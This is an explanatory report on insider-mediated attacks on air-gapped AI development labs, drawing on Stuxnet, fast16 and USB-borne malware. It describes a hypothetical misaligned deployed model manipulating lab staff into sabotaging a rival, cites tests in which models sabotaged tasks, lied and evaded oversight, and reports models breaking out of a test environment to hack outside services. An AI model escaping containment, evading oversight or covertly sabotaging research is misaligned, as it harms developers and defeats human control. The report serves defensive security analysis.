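# Insider-mediated compromise of air-gapped AI development environments

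## What is an air-gapped AI development environment, and who is an insider?

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from every other network, including the internet. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants use air gaps to protect their most critical systems. An attacker who cannot reach a machine through a cable or radio link has to reach it through the people who work with it or the things they bring in. An isolated laboratory is an AI developer that trains and tests its models on air-gapped machines. AI companies and security specialists have begun to plan for such laboratories, mainly because they worry that foreign states will steal or sabotage the most capable models.

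An air gap can enclose more than one building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an air-gapped network that spans several sites, with encrypted lines between them. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that draws on security staff from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure the long-distance lines against a hostile state.

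No air gap is complete, because a laboratory that let nothing in could do no work. Staff enter and leave each day, chips and replacement parts arrive, and software needs updates to fix known flaws. Removable media, meaning USB drives, external disks and other portable storage, carry files where there is no network connection, and the draft standard relies on encrypted physical media for large transfers out of its most protected enclaves. Language models also need training data, much of which developers collect from public websites or buy from brokers. Thiergart and colleagues compare this data to hardware components, because an upstream supplier can hide an attack in either. They concede that the best current screening is not enough against a sophisticated adversary.

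Ideas cross an air gap most easily. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a report on protecting AI models from theft, noted that a model's architecture (the design fixed before training starts) is small enough to leave a building "in the mind of an engineer". An engineer who reads a paper or asks a chatbot for advice at home can also bring ideas into work without carrying anything a guard could find. RAND identified 38 ways attackers might steal a model, including through digital access to air-gapped networks, portable devices, suppliers and recruited staff. Its examples of severe breaches at well-defended organisations include the Iranian nuclear programme, where the Stuxnet worm reached isolated machines.

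### What an isolated laboratory holds

Security planners most often discuss protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what it can do. Training is expensive (RAND cites a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4), but whoever steals the finished weights can run the model cheaply and without the developer's restrictions. Other assets include the training code and algorithms, the data, the computing clusters and the results of experiments. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect a model's inputs and outputs, because an adversary could poison the inputs or use the outputs to train a copy.

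Theft takes information out of the laboratory, while sabotage deliberately damages the integrity or progress of the work and only requires getting something harmful in. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so a physical limit on outgoing traffic can block their theft even after other measures have failed. The limit does much less to protect algorithmic secrets, which may amount to a few lines of code. Limiting traffic does not prevent sabotage, because a harmful input can be tiny. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in data poisoning, in which researchers manipulated a model's output by planting as few as 100 examples in its training data. The experiment shows that small inputs can do damage, but not that an outsider could get them past a laboratory's own checks.

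Sabotage also has a motive separate from theft. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that rivals who had drawn level and had little left to steal would still gain from slowing each other down. On this argument, the incentive rises steeply once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, because a project that loses a few weeks at that point might never catch up. Covert damage that merely wastes computing time could be enough. Thiergart did not claim to know how long a setback a project could survive, so the argument explains why a rival might attempt sabotage but not how likely the attempt would be to succeed.

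### Who counts as an insider

In 2012, the US National Insider Threat Task Force gave the standard American definition of insider threat: the danger that someone with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to damage US national security, whether by espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure or the loss or degradation of a department's resources. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reduce the idea to two elements, authorised access and a damaging act by the person who has it. A person can meet this definition without malice, even while believing the act to be harmless or righteous. At an AI laboratory, insiders therefore include researchers, executives and the contractor who services the cooling system.

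Insiders differ in how they come to do harm. A willing insider knowingly takes part, whether for money, out of conviction or because of a grievance. RAND's list of methods includes bribery and placing a candidate in a job for the purpose. A coerced insider also acts knowingly, but under threat. A deceived insider thinks the task is legitimate because someone has made it look that way. A careless insider breaks or forgets a rule without anyone's encouragement. Deceived and careless insiders can become unwitting carriers, who bring something harmful across an air gap.

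Vetting is most likely to work against willing insiders, and perhaps against people whose debts or secrets make them easy to coerce. It does much less about a loyal, competent engineer who trusts the wrong file or advice. That kind of insider matters most here, because an AI model used for everyday work supplies both files and advice.

Pistillo and colleagues apply the insider definition to AI models. Government agencies now give models access to classified networks and sensitive data, and in tests models have sabotaged tasks, lied and tried to evade oversight. They conclude that such a model poses an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from a human one, though they grant that behaviour in contrived tests may not carry over to real use. They are concerned with models already inside the organisation. A model outside an air gap has no authorised access and can affect the laboratory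 only through a human who has it.

### A model outside, a rival inside

In the scenario under study, one developer has a deployed model, meaning an AI model already in use by people outside the team that built it. Another organisation is building a competing system in an isolated laboratory, with no network connection to the deployed model. Some of the laboratory's staff use the deployed model for code, research summaries and private questions, and they are the only link between the two systems.

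That link could lead to harm for three different reasons. One is that the model might act on its own aims. This would be misalignment, which means that a model has or acts on aims its developers and users did not intend. The model would need an aim that the rival project threatened, a way to recognise that a user worked there, and the skill to influence that user without its own developer noticing. Whether present models meet each of these conditions is an empirical question.

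Alternatively, a state or company might use the model as a tool. This is close to ordinary espionage, with software doing part of the work of a recruiter or forger. The model needs no aims of its own, but it must be capable enough and follow the instructions it is given.

The model might also be wrong by accident. It produces faulty code or a false claim about a training method, an engineer brings the mistake into the air-gapped environment, and an expensive experiment fails. This is not sabotage by the definition above, because nobody intended it. This scenario also needs the fewest assumptions, because models make mistakes every day.

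These three cases may look identical from inside the laboratory. A subtle bug that ruins a training run has the same effect whether a misaligned model planted it, a foreign service ordered it or a model introduced it by mistake, and the engineer who brought it in may be equally innocent each time. A reviewer who checks incoming code can therefore catch the bug without knowing who, if anyone, intended it. Judging how likely an attack is, however, depends almost entirely on distinguishing the three.

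### RAND's five security levels

Most public discussion of how well AI companies protect their models uses a scale from RAND, which interviewed 32 specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each level corresponds to the attackers that a system could probably withstand, and comes with a list of suggested measures.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some measures on staff and isolation |
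|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers; guarded data centres; regular training |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme; joint authorisation of sensitive steps; sweeps for unauthorised devices |
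| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage of weights; a ban on unauthorised devices; occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights; supervised access for everyone; routine device inspections |

RAND's security levels first address insiders at SL3. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a system at SL2, which isn't designed to stop them. It requires a completely isolated network only at SL5, and even there it exempts weights in production use. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national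 security agencies.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

The scale is an imperfect measure of security against a model that works through staff. RAND built it around the theft of weights and deliberately left out data poisoning, so a laboratory could score well and still be open to sabotage. Its list of attackers includes a disgruntled employee, but a loyal employee who has been tricked appears only as a route for an outsider. A misaligned model also does not fit neatly into a ranking of attackers by budget and manpower. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the levels for risks from misalignment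 and automated AI research. It acknowledges that RAND did not design them for that purpose, but calls them the most useful reference available.

### How isolated AI companies are now

Outside estimates put the leading companies near SL3, two levels short of a full air gap. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. Thiergart added that no company had publicly stated its level. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the companies at roughly SL3 and credits Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, with a few measures closer to SL4. Neither estimate is based on an audit. The lapses listed in the essay suggest that SL3 may be too high. In April 2026, for example, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's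 access.

Google has been the most specific. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) describes the security of Google's models as "aligned with RAND SL2", though this may well have changed since. The company's 2026 framework recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI development and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of its AI research teams, but adds that the whole field must adopt SL4 together. These recommendations are for future models, and even SL4 is below the level at which RAND calls for a completely isolated network.

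Press reports in July 2025 made OpenAI sound much closer to an air gap. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, described fingerprint scanners at the doors and proprietary technology on isolated, offline computers. Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025) added that only staff with explicit clearance for the o1 model could discuss it in shared offices during its development. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) makes clear that both accounts derive from one Financial Times article, which relied on unnamed people close to the company, so they count as a single anonymously sourced report. "Proprietary technology" could also mean anything from a store of algorithms to an entire training cluster.

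OpenAI's own statements a year later show that its research as a whole does not run behind an air gap. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused work in its research clusters wherever frontier models could run code or use tools able to reach the internet. Clusters where this was possible had no air gap. OpenAI has since put more barriers between its riskier workloads and the internet, so that one compromised workload should not by itself open a way out. These barriers divide a connected network into better-guarded parts. OpenAI may also keep some machines offline, as the Financial Times described.

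Anthropic has published the most about what full isolation would take. In the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By 19 October, it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security and looked into the systems that would take longest to change for air-gapped operation. It did this largely to measure lost productivity, and put off the matching physical security in favour of other work. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

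The SL5 task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. On the public record, then, companies are preparing for isolated frontier AI laboratories. A secret state programme might already work this way, and would have little reason to announce it.

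## How did sabotage reach Iran's isolated nuclear programme?

Stuxnet, malicious software, attacked the centrifuges at Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Natanz from about 2007 until 2010. The plant had no internet connection, and reporters still disagree about who first carried the software inside. The attack is the best-documented case of sabotage across an air gap. Researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel.

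A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, at very high speed. Iran used an old European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical study of the attack, reports that Iran never got these centrifuges to run reliably. The country made new ones faster than the old ones broke, and added a protection system that cut off failed machines so the rest could keep running. Staff at Natanz were therefore used to losing centrifuges, and a few more losses would not have alarmed them.

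### Preparing the attack

Before Stuxnet, saboteurs had slipped tampered mechanical and electrical parts into Iran's supplies, according to Langner, who thought that Stuxnet's makers drew on the same expertise. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on the operation, gives a timeline in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zero Day, 2026). In November 2005, the attackers registered internet addresses for communicating with Stuxnet. Early in 2006, they ran a sabotage test in the United States and showed the results to President George W. Bush, who then authorised the operation. They revised the code that May, and someone installed it in Iran in the autumn of 2007.

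Zetter (2025) told a committee of the US Congress in *Fully Operational* that the attackers built centrifuges from the same materials and to the same design as Iran's and tried the attack on them. Langner had inferred much the same from the code, and argued that the test centrifuges must have contained real uranium gas because empty ones respond quite differently.

They also needed to know the plant in detail. According to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), which summarised reporting by the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, Germany supplied technical details of the Siemens control systems that ran the centrifuges. SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet* relayed an account in which a recruited engineer sent back data from Natanz itself, which the programmers used to fit their code to the plant.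 Langner also remarked on how detailed the intelligence was.

### From the first version to discovery

The 2007 version of Stuxnet interfered with valves so that pressure built up inside some of the centrifuges, while operators in the control room saw recordings of normal operation. The attack was deliberately limited. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that it targeted only six of the 18 linked groups of centrifuges in a section of the plant, which could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. Langner also thought the attackers took great care to avoid a catastrophe, because Iranian engineers would have traced its cause fairly easily. Zetter believes they wanted to slow enrichment to buy time for diplomacy.

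This first version could not spread far by itself. Somebody had to install it on a machine or pass on an infected file that an engineer would open. In 2009 the attackers switched to a second version, which altered the speed of the centrifuges and could copy itself across trusted networks and through USB sticks. Langner found it much simpler and much easier to detect than the first. By then the engineers at Natanz knew their centrifuges had a problem, but Stuxnet hid its changes when they inspected the control code.

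VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found the second version of Stuxnet in 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz. Analysts at first assumed it was meant for espionage, as such software usually is. Zetter attributes the discovery to the attackers, who had become reckless and added too many ways for Stuxnet to spread. Langner argues that contractors who worked at Natanz took infected laptops to their other clients, and that Stuxnet spread further through remote connections between those firms. This account rejects the popular story that a programming error released it onto the open internet. Langner put the number of infected computers at roughly 100,000, while Zetter puts it in the millions but says nobody knows the exact figure.

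### How much damage it did

No outsider has inspected the broken centrifuges, so every estimate rests on indirect evidence. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives the lower figure for losses, based on international inspectors' quarterly reports. Press coverage such as *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* (Bob) gives the higher one. Estimates of the delay vary more. *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) repeats a common press estimate, whereas Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, doubts that Stuxnet achieved much at all. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, whose position is in between.

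| Source | Centrifuges lost | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Albright and colleagues | About 1,000 replaced in late 2009 or early 2010, possibly because of Stuxnet | No estimate of delay in this count |
| Bob | Around 2,000 | A delay |
| Langner | No count; the number of infected controllers is unknown | About two years' setback |
| DutchNews.nl | No count | Several years' delay |
| Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute | No count | At best a temporary slow-down in enrichment |
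| Barzashka | Evidence circumstantial and inconclusive | Possibly a net benefit to Iran |

The firmest figure is the 1,000 centrifuges that Iran replaced, but the cause of their failure is an inference. The Christian Science Monitor compared them with a peak of 8,692 installed, so the loss was more than a tenth of the plant's centrifuges. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, but Albright and colleagues thought this was more than expected. Langner was convinced that the code was meant for Natanz, but he acknowledged that the 2009 problems could have had another cause.

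Losing many centrifuges need not have delayed Iran for long, because it had so many spares. By Langner's count, it was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) found that the number enriching uranium dropped below 4,000 around the turn of 2010 and was back to about 6,000 a year later. The stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. These figures fit a delay of perhaps a year better than one of several years, but nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded without the attack.

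Stuxnet also made Iran's engineers distrust their own equipment. Zetter writes in Zero Day that after 2010 they had reason to suspect sabotage whenever anything went wrong. A laboratory that has found one deliberate fault similarly has to question all its earlier results.

### Who carried it in

The first public hint came before Stuxnet was publicly known. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) relayed a report in the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf that the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, had run a top-secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's arms industry, and had recently recalled one of its agents.

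In 2019 Zetter and the Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk gave a fuller account in Yahoo News. They reported that the AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of American and Israeli intelligence. He got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic from what Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility* calls a phony cover company. He either loaded Stuxnet from a USB drive himself or infected the system of an engineer at the plant. The Times of Israel notes that the story relied on four unnamed intelligence sources. One said the mole was "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz".

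Modderkolk revised this account in De Volkskrant in January 2024, after two years of research and interviews with dozens of people, 19 of them from the two Dutch intelligence services. He now identified the infiltrator as a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* explains why van Sabben would have suited the job. He had technical training, worked for a heavy transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The AIVD reportedly recruited him in 2005. According to one source, the malware entered Natanz on a water pump that van Sabben installed there.

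The claim that a water pump delivered Stuxnet is the weakest part of the story. Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, talked to the newspaper but would not confirm the method because it was still classified. Van Sabben had died in a motorcycle accident and could not be asked. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* quotes the researcher Wouter Scherpenisse, who cautions that even the AIVD's active participation "cannot be stated with certainty".

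De Volkskrant also reported that van Sabben may not have known what he was delivering. According to Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024), neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation or the nature of the virus. His family remembered that he seemed to panic at around the time of the attack, which might mean that he knew more or only that he guessed. If the newspaper is right, van Sabben was a willing agent who didn't know what he was carrying, and an intelligence service could keep an operation secret even from the person who delivered the malware.

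Langner inferred from the later version's code that it entered through contractors. He reasoned that the attackers made it spread by itself because they had lost their direct route to people with authorised access, or because outside firms they could not reach had installed the system they now wanted to attack. In his account, they therefore infected contractors, whose own security was much weaker than the plant's and who would sooner or later bring their laptops and USB sticks to work and plug them in, "unchallenged by any guards". Langner thought such unwitting helpers far more important than the few insiders who might turn malicious, and complained that specialists had spent years discussing only malicious insiders.

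The attackers could have used an infiltrator in 2007 and contractors from 2009. The recall of a Dutch agent in 2008 would explain why they needed a new route, though nobody has shown that this agent was the one who reached Natanz. The 2019 and 2024 reports, however, disagree about the infiltrator's nationality and what he carried. Modderkolk worked on both, so the 2024 report is a correction by one of the same reporters, not independent confirmation.

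Analysts have both versions of the code, which fits the equipment at Natanz and very little else. Because the plant was isolated, the code had to arrive with a person or an object. These points do not depend on anonymous sources. It is plausible that a Dutch-run agent brought in the first version, and many people in a position to know support this account, but they remain unnamed. Langner inferred the contractor route from the design of the software. It is a good inference, and the way Stuxnet later turned up at other companies supports it.

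### Fast16 and the altered calculations

Stuxnet broke machines, whereas fast16, another program from the same period, altered the results of calculations. It became publicly known only in April 2026. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne had noticed its name in hacking tools that the group known as the Shadow Brokers stole from the US National Security Agency and leaked in 2017. He found a copy in 2019 but could not work out its purpose. He and the independent researcher Vitaly Kamluk, using AI for part of the analysis, eventually established that it tampered with high-precision engineering and physics software.

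SentinelLABS, the company's research arm, said Fast16 introduced "small but systematic errors" that could slow a research programme or degrade what it built, according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*. In May 2026 Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the programs the malware interfered with and concluded that the attackers were targeting simulations of nuclear detonations. The malware did not interfere with other uses of the same software.

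It also spread to the other computers on a network, so that an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine got the same false result. Repeating a calculation is a good way to catch a random fault. Suppose that each of two computers makes a random error once in a thousand runs. Both would then go wrong together only once in a million runs, and they would hardly ever produce the same wrong number, so an engineer who sees them agree has good reason to trust the answer. If both computers carry the same tampered software, they will agree every time and the agreement proves nothing. The check has failed, and the engineer is now more confident than before. (A recomputation helps only if it is independent of whatever corrupted the first one.)

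The engineers also could not easily check the result against reality. The physicist David Albright, whose institute studied the case, told Zero Day that Iran's weapons work had probably been reduced to computer simulation by then, without physical tests. Albright thought that a reading a few per cent too low would not have looked odd on a graph. The engineers would have concluded that their design was wrong and kept trying to fix a problem that did not exist. Symantec's Vikram Thakur pointed out that people still mostly trusted their computers in 2005.

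Symantec is less sure that the sabotage went unnoticed. Fast16 changed some values but left related ones alone, and an expert might have spotted the mismatch. The attackers also seem to have added support for an older release of the software after adding support for a newer one. One explanation is that the engineers had gone back to the older release because the newer one was giving strange results, and the attackers followed. If so, the engineers noticed a problem but wrongly blamed the newer release.

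This is a closer parallel for an AI laboratory than the centrifuges are. Staff can count broken centrifuges and take them apart, whereas AI researchers work mostly with measurements, such as how far a change to the training method improved a model's score, and use them to choose the next experiment. Someone who could shift those measurements slightly might lead researchers to drop a good method or spend months of computing time on a bad one. Most new research ideas fail, so one more disappointing result would arouse little suspicion. Unlike Iran's weapons designers, who had no bomb to test, the laboratory can test the finished model on new tasks and on separate equipment, although this may come too late to recover the lost time.

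It is not known how well fast16 worked. Albright considers Iran the likely target because of the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers must have had, but cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. Early guesses about its purpose also differed. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), written before Symantec's analysis, suggested that false results might make engineers overrate a material that would later fail. Albright doubts that the errors would have reached real hardware.

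The case for an American author is circumstantial and rests largely on the leaked NSA tools, which mention fast16 in a way that implies the agency or an ally made it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, praises SentinelOne's technical work but argues that the timing of the disclosure served American psychological warfare in the Middle East. Antiy also disputed the claim that fast16 showed state cyber-sabotage began five years earlier than previously thought, and Zetter likewise treats fast16 and Stuxnet as contemporaries.

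The evidence is thinnest on the air gap. Symantec found that fast16 was built to spread within one network and not leave it, which would suit an isolated site but would also suit attackers who wanted to avoid attention. Zero Day describes the targets of both programs as air-gapped. Fast16 shows what sabotage of research could look like once malware is inside, but nobody has published an account of how fast16 got in or named anyone who carried it.

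### What the attackers had to know and spend

Both programs depended on knowledge that was hard to get and quickly went out of date. Iran changed the number of centrifuges in each group over the years, and Langner points out that any such change would have made the first version of Stuxnet useless. Fast16 could handle up to ten builds of the simulation software. Symantec says this suggests that the operation followed its victims' updates for years, probably with new intelligence whenever they switched builds.

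Hayden reportedly told one of De Volkskrant's sources that Stuxnet cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop, but the security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hyppönen doubted the figure. If the figure is roughly right, Stuxnet cost at least as much as the $1 billion budget that Thiergart and colleagues assign to an SL5 attacker. Langner thought the operation had needed a state to gather the intelligence, infiltrate the plant and, above all, test the attack on a working copy of the plant.

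Langner did not think that every imitation would need so much. An attacker who gives up precision can choose targets that use standard equipment, where knowledge of one site applies to many others. An AI laboratory probably builds on a lot of open-source software that anyone can study and test, so a crude fault in a common tool would be much easier to prepare than Stuxnet. But a fault that shifts one project's results undetected would have to fit that project's own code and methods, which the laboratory keeps secret and changes often. The attackers of 2005 could send agents and intercept communications to learn such details, while a deployed model acting by itself would have to learn them from what the staff chose to tell it.

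## How have removable drives carried attacks into other isolated networks?

Stuxnet took years of preparation, but much cruder software has also crossed air gaps. In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a signal from a program, agent.btz, that was trying to contact its maker from deep inside the military's classified networks. It was a variant of a three-year-old worm, a program that copies itself between machines. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, notes that Symantec had rated the original worm's risk as "very low" the year before. Pentagon officials nonetheless considered this the most serious breach ever of their classified systems.

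Agent.btz reached both the network for secret material and the one for top-secret intelligence. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) describes such networks as typically air-gapped. Shachtman wrote that they had "the thinnest of connections" to the internet, so their isolation may not have been complete. But all accounts agree that agent.btz came in on a USB drive.

### How agent.btz got in

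Two years later, William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, gave the official account in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, and that somebody had inserted the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code then spread through a network of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. According to Garamone (2010), in *Lynn*, he added in a speech soon afterwards that someone had been using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

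The officials who spoke to Nakashima were less sure than Lynn about how the infection began. Most of the infections were in Afghanistan, and they thought it likely that a soldier, official or contractor there had used a drive at an internet café and later plugged it into a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, and spent months looking for the first one, but never found it. Lynn's story of one laptop at one base was therefore more precise than the investigation could support, unless he had evidence that these officials did not know of or would not discuss.

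Conference slides by the Israeli researcher Mordechai Guri (2018) give a third version, in which the infected drive had been lying in the base's parking lot. Neither Lynn nor Nakashima mentions this. A drive left outside the base would mean that someone chose the target, whereas an infection picked up at a café could have been chance. Agent.btz had already been circulating on the internet for months, which makes chance more plausible.

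Officials suspected Russian intelligence almost from the start, and Russia denied it. Some former officials told Nakashima that criminals might have written the worm, or that others had adapted a program of Russian origin. Officers involved in the clean-up told Shachtman that the evidence had never been clear. Lynn, asked by Shachtman about these doubts, repeated that agent.btz was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not say how he knew. He agreed that it was not a very capable threat, and thought this showed how badly the military needed a new approach.

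Nobody has shown that the worm stole anything. Nakashima's sources said they had no evidence that it had reached its controller or passed on secret documents, and an officer told Shachtman it was unclear whether any information had got out.

### The clean-up and the ban

The military called its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. Because agent.btz kept checking for instructions, the NSA team could send it one that made it shut down. Staff then had to take infected computers offline one by one and clean them. The whole effort took nearly 14 months, according to Shachtman. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer for over a month. The worm did so much harm mainly because the military did not know its own systems well enough to respond.

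In November 2008 the Defense Department banned USB drives worldwide. IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008* lists digital cameras, handheld computers and printers among the other devices the department suspended. Officers in the field objected because many used drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The department relaxed the ban in February 2010, but in December it again barred removable media from all classified machines, as eWEEK reported. By then WikiLeaks had begun to publish 250,000 American diplomatic cables, and the military was worried about data leaving its networks. A laboratory that bans drives without giving staff another way to move files is likely to face similar pressure to relax the ban.

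### The 17 known toolkits

The broadest survey of such attacks, by the Slovak security company ESET (2021), compared 17 "frameworks", or sets of malicious programs that work together to reach isolated networks. Its press release described these as all the frameworks known at the time. Four had come to light in the first half of 2020. ESET relied mostly on earlier publications by more than ten organisations and did some analysis of its own. It knew three of the frameworks only from the leaked Vault 7 documents and had never seen a copy of the software.

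Every framework used USB drives to carry data across the air gap, attacked Windows computers, and did some kind of spying. More than three-quarters exploited how Windows handled shortcuts or automatically started programs on a drive. About half could only send information out, so the attackers could not send the software new commands once it was inside.

ESET's finding that all 17 frameworks served espionage means that each one gathered information, not that spying was always the main purpose. The 17 include Stuxnet and agent.btz, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*. ESET counted Stuxnet as espionage because it also collected information about Siemens engineering projects on the computers it infected. Elsewhere in its study, ESET acknowledged sabotage in "at least one case".

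ESET's selection criteria also favour espionage. To qualify, a framework needed a hidden offline channel between the isolated system and the attacker, either in both directions or only outwards. Sabotage software can do its damage without reporting back, and software that did so would not have qualified, so the sample will contain mostly espionage tools. The finding on USB drives is stronger, because ESET would have accepted any other medium that carried data across the gap.

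### Attacks published since 2021

ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spy group that had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus since at least August 2019. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group used a newer and more flexible set of tools against a government organisation in a European Union country. Both sets used USB drives. ESET found one set in 2022 but could not link it to any known group until it came across matching tools at the European organisation, CPO Magazine reported.

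ESET did not determine how GoldenJackal first gained access. Security Boulevard's *GoldenJackal Targets Embassies, Steals Data from Air-Gapped Systems* (2024) adds that the Russian security company Kaspersky had earlier caught the group using tampered software and malicious documents. Neither company could identify the country behind the group. One tool contains an expression typical of Turla, a Russia-based group, but this suggests only that the developers spoke Russian.

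The newest case involves APT37, a group backed by North Korea. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, reported that the security company Zscaler discovered the campaign in December 2025. The software ran on Windows, used removable drives to pass commands and data to and from isolated computers, and could record keystrokes, sound and video. Five of its six tools were new to researchers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*. The bait was an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article, which suggests that the target was interested in North Korean media. The campaign shows that states still build tools for crossing air gaps, but Park does not name any isolated network that the group entered, so the report does not establish that this attack succeeded.

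### The people who carried the drives

Staff made most of these attacks possible without knowing it. ESET calls most of the frameworks "connected", meaning that the attackers first infected a computer with internet access and then relied on somebody to carry a drive between it and the isolated network. The carrier might be moving a report or a software update for work. To get information out, the attackers also needed someone to bring a drive back, which was likely if staff moved files regularly.

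The harmful program could start by itself when someone inserted the drive, or when they opened what looked like a normal document or installer. Either way, the person carried the attack unwittingly. ESET also found a few "offline" frameworks that involved no internet-connected computer, which it took as a sign that the attackers had an operator or collaborator on site to prepare the drive and collect the results. Some of these frameworks needed a person to start the program deliberately, so willing insiders did take part, though rarely.

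An attack can start with someone who works outside the target organisation. Tropic Trooper, a group looking for defence and naval documents, chose related organisations with weaker security and used them to reach its targets. The security company Trend Micro watched the group move from a military hospital into the military's physically isolated network. Langner similarly describes contractors bringing the later version of Stuxnet into Natanz. For an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be an equipment supplier or a university whose researchers exchange files with its staff.

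Ramsay, another of the 17, could hide inside ordinary programs. *Ramsay Malware*, by the security specialist Schneier, relays the likely explanation that users moved the infected programs between their company's networks until some reached an isolated machine. ESET could not find out how the attackers retrieved the stolen documents.

Some of the people who carried these drives were careless, like the supposed visitor to the Afghan internet café, but others may have followed every rule. If Lynn's version is right, the person who brought in agent.btz was transferring data between two military networks, which was ordinary work at the time.

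### Sound, light and heat

Researchers have shown that isolated computers can leak data without any drive. *Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier, 2018) describes several demonstrations by Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University. The team sent data through fan noise, changes in air temperature and a blinking hard-drive light that a drone filmed from outside the window. They also got data out of a computer inside a metal enclosure designed to block all radio signals.

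In 2021 ESET knew of alleged sightings of such techniques in real attacks, but none that anyone had publicly analysed and confirmed. This still appears to be true in late 2026. GoldenJackal and APT37 both used removable drives, which are simpler and carry far more data. Spies may have used other signals undetected, but a defender with limited money has good reason to deal with drives first, as ESET recommends.

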